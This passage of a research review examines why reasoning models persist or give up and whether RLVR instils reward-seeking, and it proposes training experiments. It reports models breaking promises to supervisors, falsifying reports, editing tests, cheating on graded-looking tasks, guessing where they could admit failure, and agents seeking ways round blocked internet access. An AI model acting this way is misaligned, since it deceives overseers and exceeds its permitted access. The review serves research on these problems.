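DeepSeek V3.2 gave up more explicitly on *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles such as connecting islands with bridges or drawing a single closed loop. It failed 592 of the 900 puzzles. A second model read the traces and found that DeepSeek explicitly surrendered in 464 of those failures, meaning that it gave up, asked for a solver or said it couldn't proceed.

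| Result | Traces | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 308 | 21,801 |
| Failed with explicit surrender | 464 | 42,425 |
| Failed without surrender | 128 | 34,632 |

DeepSeek V3.2 worked at length before giving up. Its shortest trace with a surrender had 22,305 tokens, more than the average for a correct solution. Maniparambil and colleagues warn that harder puzzles produce both longer traces and more surrenders, so the length doesn't show that the model quits only after a certain amount of effort.

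Models that gave up might not have succeeded by continuing. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks that require a model to track an exact state through many steps, as grid puzzles do. GPT-4o's accuracy on one such task was 78% when the solution took 10 steps and 34% when it took 30. Prompting models to reason for longer raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, while letting them use programs raised it from 17–42% to 76–94%. They conclude that such failures come mainly from a limit on what the networks can track. If so, stopping after 40,000 tokens may be sensible.

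Agents can persist even after failure is visible. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the model Kimi-K3 software-repair tasks and cut off its internet access. The agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other ways to reach the blocked resources, and they wrote substantially more than they did with a connection. Each retry was reasonable on its own, though, and Zeng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the surrounding software, which neither reported the restriction to the model nor ended the attempt.

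### Abandoning one approach for another

The first well-known complaint about how reasoning models fail was that they abandon promising lines of reasoning too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* introduced the term "underthinking" for this in January 2025. It counted changes of approach, marked by words such as "alternatively", in the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen developers. The models changed approach more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and more often on harder problems.

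*SmartSwitch* (2025) also found that hasty switching became more frequent as problems got harder and was more common in wrong answers from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It notes that switching is useful when an approach has failed, so a count of switches alone doesn't show that a model underthinks. Wang and colleagues extended the finding to unsolved mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed strategy about once every 860 tokens at level 0 and once every 550 at level 3. For Kimi K2.6, the interval fell from about 690 tokens to 290, even though its attempts got slightly longer overall.

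Kimi K2.6 therefore gave up on individual approaches sooner but was as persistent with the problem as before. In all three studies, it is unclear whether switching approaches leads to failure or models switch often because none of their ideas works.

Models can also be too slow to leave an approach. Maniparambil and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 the opening moves of bridge puzzles and asked it to finish them. It solved 66% when the moves were correct and 45% when they were wrong from the start. On the hardest puzzles, its success rate fell from 32% to 8%. It often failed to detect the error and backtrack. Since the wrong moves came from the prompt, the model may have been less likely to abandon them than moves it had generated itself. Still, this kind of persistence seems to come from failing to detect a mistake rather than from a bias against stopping.

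### Admitting failure, and the role of RLVR

The evidence differs for the three kinds of persistence. Models often drop individual approaches quickly, and they work on hard problems for a long time but not indefinitely. Their most consistent behavior is refusing to admit failure in the final answer. A HorizonMath trace from DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a problem about the volume of a knot, illustrates the difference. After several failed guesses, the model wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and then submitted another guess.

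Models guess partly because of the instructions. HorizonMath requires a program that returns a solution, TopoBench requires a completed grid, and neither gives credit for admitting failure, so a person taking either test might guess too.

Most of these studies test only finished models, so they can't show whether RLVR contributed. The exception is Guan and colleagues' experiment, which included correctness-only training on Countdown puzzles. This training raised the futile rate on Countdown from 65.5% to 99.0% in the smaller model and from 78.6% to 95.0% in the larger, so the models almost stopped giving up on the kind of puzzle they were trained on. On Sudoku, the rate fell by 4 points in one model and rose by 3 in the other, so the unwillingness to admit failure did not clearly transfer even to another puzzle. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found that mathematics training reduced abstention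 on factual questions.

The Sudoku result is weak evidence against transfer, since the futile rate was already above 80% and had little room to rise. Both models had also been trained extensively beforehand, so the experiment shows the effect of additional RLVR and not what originally made them persist. The larger model even became less accurate on Countdown, so its training may have gone wrong in some other way.

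A reward for correctness alone would still explain why models give up more readily in their reasoning traces than in their answers, since a model loses its chance of a reward only if it gives up in the answer.

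## Experiments that could tell rewarded effort from pursuit of a goal

A model that submits another guess after fifty failed attempts might value the work, be pursuing the score, or just have a habit of producing answers. All three explanations predict the same behaviour wherever attempts have usually been rewarded, so observing the model for longer won't distinguish them. Researchers can distinguish them by changing what the model believes about reward while keeping the task the same.

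### Opposite beliefs about the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They used checkpoints (saved copies) from early and late in one long reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The simplest method would be to tell the model in its prompt what the grader rewards, but a capable model may disbelieve this or take it for a test. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. So the researchers changed o3's beliefs by fine-tuning. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief was true. The researchers trained o3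 to predict this text. The documents described what the grader rewards but didn't show any model acting on this, since o3 might simply have imitated such a model.

Changing one belief would not be enough. If a model learns that graders like a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, defines the "grader gap" as the difference in behaviour between the two copies. For a broken promise it is

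$$\text{gap} = P(\text{break} \mid \text{grader rewards completion}) - P(\text{break} \mid \text{grader rewards honesty}).$$

A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the leadership has a negative gap.

In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then do a programming task that required the tool. It could keep its promise and leave the task unfinished, or break the promise and finish. Each percentage below comes from about 300 attempts.

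| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same 87% rate, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Almost the whole gap comes from the copy that learned the opposite. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level, probably because both made honesty and promises more prominent. The fine-tuning evidently has side effects, so the difference between the two copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone.

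A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and made 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preference grew during the run. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and an invented European law, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more obedient to whatever its documents described. On two of the four main tests, though, the grader's influence grew less, and the evidence that it grew was mixed.

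Redwood Research used RLVR to train two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks that a model could pass by editing the tests. On one coding preference, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This training rewarded cheating, so ordinary mathematics training might not have the same effect, and vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3. The o3 evidence comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

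### How close this comes to devaluation

The belief experiment resembles outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter makes food less attractive to a rat without changing what the rat knows about the lever. Højmark and colleagues instead changed which action the model expected to earn a high score, without changing how attractive the score was. A pure habit should persist after either change, because it doesn't depend on expected results. The late checkpoint's promise-breaking did not persist, so most of it can't have been a habit in this sense. A liking for effort doesn't explain the difference either, since the programming task took the same work whatever the model believed.

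This is the best evidence so far that something like persistence in a model can depend on a goal. Breaking a promise in order to finish a task is one way to avoid giving up, and the documents presented an honest admission of failure as the alternative. But the researchers compared rates of broken promises, falsified reports and coding styles. They did not test whether the beliefs changed how long the model reasoned or how often it abstained on unanswerable questions. A model could break rules to please a grader and still write 5,000 tokens about a dog's dose out of habit.

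The documents taught the model that the grader rewards honesty, which gave it a reason to keep its promise as well as removing a reason to finish the task. The fall to 9% reflects both changes. A test closer to devaluation would use a grader that discards the response regardless of its content.

The late checkpoint's behaviour fits poorly with one part of the theory of learned industriousness. Eisenberger's students made fewer false claims of success after solving hard problems, yet this checkpoint broke its promise in nearly nine out of ten attempts even before it learned anything new about the grader. This could still be consistent with the theory if training had often rewarded the checkpoint for shortcuts rather than effort.

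### Changes that appear mainly in graded tasks

Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied how far the effects of bad rewards spread. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, for their August 2026 study they deliberately trained a version of Claude in the most flawed training environments they could find. The model learned to cheat on tasks that resembled tests. It behaved no worse than the ordinary Claude on requests with no sign of grading, but it did behave worse when the researchers made a request look graded.

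Narrow training can change behaviour outside the setting where it took place. In 2025, Owain Evans and co-workers trained a model on examples of insecure code, and it began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The contrast between the two studies shows that a change can be large in one kind of situation and nearly absent in another. But the studies differ in model, training method and behaviour, so they don't show that the effects of reinforcement learning generally spread less than those of imitation.

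If a model's unwillingness to abstain depends on context in the same way, benchmarks will overstate it, especially if they keep the format used in training, as Shi and colleagues' tests do. Researchers could give a model the same unanswerable question as an exam item and as an ordinary message, and compare its abstention rates before and after RLVR.

Effort that depends on context could come from either a goal or a habit. A model pursuing a high score has less reason to persist when nobody is grading, but a habit can also need a cue, which may be the exam format. The effort that Eisenberger's students had learned also depended on who set the task, so learned industriousness is compatible with dependence on context.

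*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, suggests a way to use context as evidence. It distinguishes reflexes, which stay the same whatever the model learns during a conversation, from the flexible pursuit of reward, which adapts. For example, a model shows a reflex when it keeps using a mannerism after the user has objected to it and the model has agreed. Flexible pursuit looks more like a series of attempts to break into a computer system, each adjusted to how the last one failed. nostalgebraist thinks nearly all the undesired effects of RLVR that people meet in routine use are reflexes, while reward pursuit appears in episodes that look graded.

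If that is right, an answering habit should appear in replies to the dog's owner, but persistence aimed at a score mostly should not. The evidence is thin. It rests largely on one person's use of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and nostalgebraist describes the hypothesis as untested. A critic replied that models regularly cheat in everyday programming too. Nostalgebraist found this plausible and compatible with the main argument, since some everyday requests may look graded to a model. The hypothesis is therefore hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance which requests look graded.

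### Rewards that follow the answers

Belief experiments use models that have already been trained. To test whether rewarding effort makes a model persist, researchers would need to control the training itself. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) shows that a classic design from animal experiments can be used for this.

The design comes from experiments on learned helplessness in the 1960s. One dog in each pair could end a series of electric shocks by pressing a panel. Its "yoked" partner received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing. A day later, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a low barrier, while the dogs that had controlled the shocks learned normally.

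Schulz replaced the dogs with two identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and the shocks with rewards in a game. Each copy answered A or B twice. The copy with control earned 1 point with 90% probability if it answered B and then A, and with 10% probability otherwise. The yoked copy received the same points in the same order, whatever it answered. Either copy lost 0.2 points if it started with B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel.

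For the copy with control, answering B then A earned an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, and no other sequence averaged more than 0.1. The yoked copy could improve its score only by avoiding the 0.2-point penalty. Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered B then A in 99% of their games. The yoked copies did so in 15% and answered A twice in 58%.

Both copies then trained on a new version of the game with different answer symbols and four different winning sequences, each in a separate run. Averaged over training, the copies with control improved by 4.02 points more than their partners (95% confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is a hundredth of the game's reward of 1. They improved more in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no reward training for the game learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so having control helped and lacking it did little harm. In the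 dogs, the difference had come mainly from the harm of lacking control.

Practice could explain much of this benefit. Schulz trained another set of copies, without rewards, to imitate the answers that the copies with control had given. These gained 3.35 points over the copies with no reward training, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control. A second experiment ruled out this explanation by training both members of each pair on identical answers written in advance and giving them the same number of rewards. Only one copy's rewards depended on the answers, and that copy learned an unfamiliar three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 percentage points on average.

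Yoking works better with models than with animals in one respect, because two copies of a model start out identical, unlike two dogs. But Schulz measured how fast the copies learned from further training, not how long they kept trying. On two of the four sequences, the copies with control started the new game behind their partners, so a faster learner may not behave any differently before training resumes. The penalty was also only a deduction from the reward. Answers A and B each take one token, so neither copy had to do more work.

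### Effort and task choice under different prompts

Existing tests of effort and free choice in models have used prompts rather than training. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models more than 1,300 small tasks, such as explaining code or counting to a billion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models, none of them a reasoning model. Each model rated its motivation for a task from 0 to 100, and in separate sessions it did the task or chose between two tasks.

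When a model picked the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. Ratings also correlated with a second language model's estimates of the effort in the responses (0.31 to 0.44) and, more weakly, with token counts (0.18 to 0.30). A model's reports about its motivation therefore partly predict what it will do. They may also reflect what people write about tasks, since the ratings correlated at 0.47 with volunteers' estimates of how motivated a typical person would be.

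The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt. When it warned that the task was probably too hard and that effort would make no difference, the models' effort scores fell and they avoided the task when they had a choice. An offer of $1,000 made them choose it more often. Threatening to take money away consistently lengthened responses, but most encouraging prompts had mixed effects on effort and quality.

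The goal-based explanation predicts the response to futility, but a model that merely follows instructions would respond the same way, because the prompt also stated that there was no point in trying hard. The choices are also a weak measure of willingness to work, because the researchers stopped each model after it chose and before it started the task.

Nahum and colleagues found that ordinary models respond to pay, punishment and futility in roughly human ways. They did not compare models before and after any stage of training, and they leave open where these responses come from. Finding the same responses in a reasoning model would therefore not show that RLVR had produced them.

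### The predictions against the findings

The table lists the existing evidence for each of the four situations where the three explanations make different predictions. "No test found" means no experiment described so far tests the prediction directly.

| Situation | Learned industriousness | Goal-based explanation | Answering-habit explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort known not to pay | No test found | Some support: the late o3 checkpoint seldom broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. No test found for reasoning length | Some support: reasoning models often work on at unanswerable questions even when their internal activity distinguishes these from answerable ones |
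| Equal reward for high or low effort | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Success rate during training | No test found | Weak support: four of five models wrote less in failed attempts at the hardest mathematics problems than at the easiest | No test found that varied the success rate, though abstention nearly vanished when training gave it no credit |
| Free choice between easy and hard tasks | No test found | Weak support: Nahum and colleagues found that models more often chose a task when the prompt offered money for it | No test found |

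None of the results reviewed here support learned industriousness, mainly because nobody has varied how hard a model must work for the same reward. The closest evidence comes from the Qwen model whose answers became shorter on mathematics and longer on science and logic, but its training was not designed to reward low effort.

The goal-based and answering-habit explanations are supported by different behaviours in different models, so both could be correct. A model may break a promise because it expects a grader to reward the result, and also overlook a missing weight because it has learned to answer every question.

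### The missing experiment

The most useful new experiment would train copies of one model to earn the same reward with different amounts of work. It would then give them opposite beliefs about the grader and test them on unrelated tasks.

The starting model should have public training data, so that researchers can check how many reasoning traces it has already seen. A "long-work" copy would train on puzzles that take many steps. A "short-work" copy would train on the same kind of puzzles, but with most of the working already in the prompt and the remaining steps made harder. The researchers would adjust the puzzles throughout training so that each copy solved about half. Under GRPO, the two copies would then receive equal rewards and equally strong updates.

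Two more copies would separate hard work from long writing:

| Copy | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Long-work | Many-step puzzles, rewarded for correct answers | Success follows hard work |
| Short-work | Puzzles with most steps supplied, rewarded for correct answers | Same reward for less work |
| Padding | Short-work puzzles, but the response must also copy out a long passage | Same length as long-work, without the reasoning |
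| Replay | Imitates all the long-work copy's responses, without rewards | Same practice, no reward for success |

The padding copy has a precedent in a 1982 biology experiment described by Soubki and colleagues, in which Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds. Males with long tails normally differ from other males in other ways too, so changing only the tail showed that length itself improved their mating success. Adding copied text would likewise change length without adding reasoning.

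The replay copy follows Schulz's imitation test. It should imitate wrong responses as well as right ones, because training only on the successes would amount to rewarding them. If the replay copy persisted as long as the long-work copy, practice at long solutions would be enough to explain the persistence.

Length could still spread in the long-work copy if its longer attempts succeeded more often. To prevent this, the researchers could track the covariance between length and the change in each response's probability, and choose puzzles that keep it near zero. They should also use the corrected version of GRPO, which doesn't favour long wrong answers. All four copies should train on the same number of task types, since *Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy model, that variety can encourage reward-seeking. None should train on unanswerable problems, because a 10% share was enough to restore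 abstention in most of Shi and colleagues' models.

After training, the researchers would fine-tune two versions of each copy on synthetic documents. In one version's documents, graders give full marks for stopping early and explaining why a question can't be answered, while users want a full attempt. The other version's documents reverse this. A third version, trained on neutral documents of the same length, would reveal side effects like those in the early o3 checkpoint.

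Researchers should draw the test questions from subjects far from the puzzles, such as veterinary dosing, contracts and travel. They would pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one to measure both abstention recall and precision. They would ask every question twice, once as an exam item and once as an ordinary message, without a system prompt about when to abstain, since such prompts raise abstention by themselves. For reasoning length, the best measure is how much the model writes after the missing fact is first identified in its trace. This excludes the work it does while the question could still reasonably seem answerable.

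A task-choice experiment would need a limited supply of tokens and an unfamiliar subject. The model would choose between a short task and a long one, then have to complete its choice. Researchers could raise the reward for the long task until the model accepts it, then use that reward to estimate *k*, the unpleasantness of effort in the formula *V* = *R* − *kE*. If a task with *E* = 1 is worth 1 point and the model accepts one with *E* = 3 only when it is worth 2.2 points, *k* is 0.6. If the model accepts the long task at 1.8 points after training, *k* has fallen to 0.4. Both tasks should have the same chance of success, because otherwise a copy that had become better at long work would accept a lower reward even if *k* had not changed.

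| Measure | Learned industriousness | Goal-based explanation | Answering-habit explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written after finding the gap | Most in the long-work copy, whatever it believes | Fewer in any copy that believes the grader rewards stopping | As many in the padding or replay copy as in the long-work copy; beliefs matter little |
| Abstention recall | No clear prediction, since a model can work hard and then abstain | Higher when the model believes abstaining earns marks | Low in every copy, whatever it believes |
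| Extra reward needed for the long task | Least in the long-work copy | The same in all copies | The same in all copies |

The results might support more than one explanation. Suppose that, after finding the gap, the long-work copy writes 3,000 tokens if it believes graders want a full attempt and 1,400 if it believes they reward stopping. Suppose the short-work copy writes 2,200 and 600 under the same two beliefs. The belief then accounts for a difference of 1,600 tokens and the training for a difference of 800. Only the padding and replay copies could show whether the 800 tokens come from rewarded effort or from practice at long responses.

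Each kind of copy would need several independent training runs. Schulz treated each pair of copies as one observation and used an exact sign-flip test. Even if every pair differs in the same direction, that test gives a p-value of 0.0625 with five pairs and 0.031 with six. Training the four kinds of copy six times on each of three sets of documents would take 72 rounds of fine-tuning, half as many as Højmark and colleagues ran on their four o3 checkpoints for the coding preferences alone. Six runs might still be too few if the effect is as small as the one in Clay and colleagues' human studies.

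A small model might show no effect of belief because it has no useful concept of a grader, or because it fails to recall the documents during the task. The o3 researchers had the same recall problem in some of their tests. They checked their method on models deliberately trained to please one authority, and this experiment should include such a model too. If that model's behaviour didn't follow the grader's supposed preferences, a lack of response in the other copies wouldn't show whether they had a goal.
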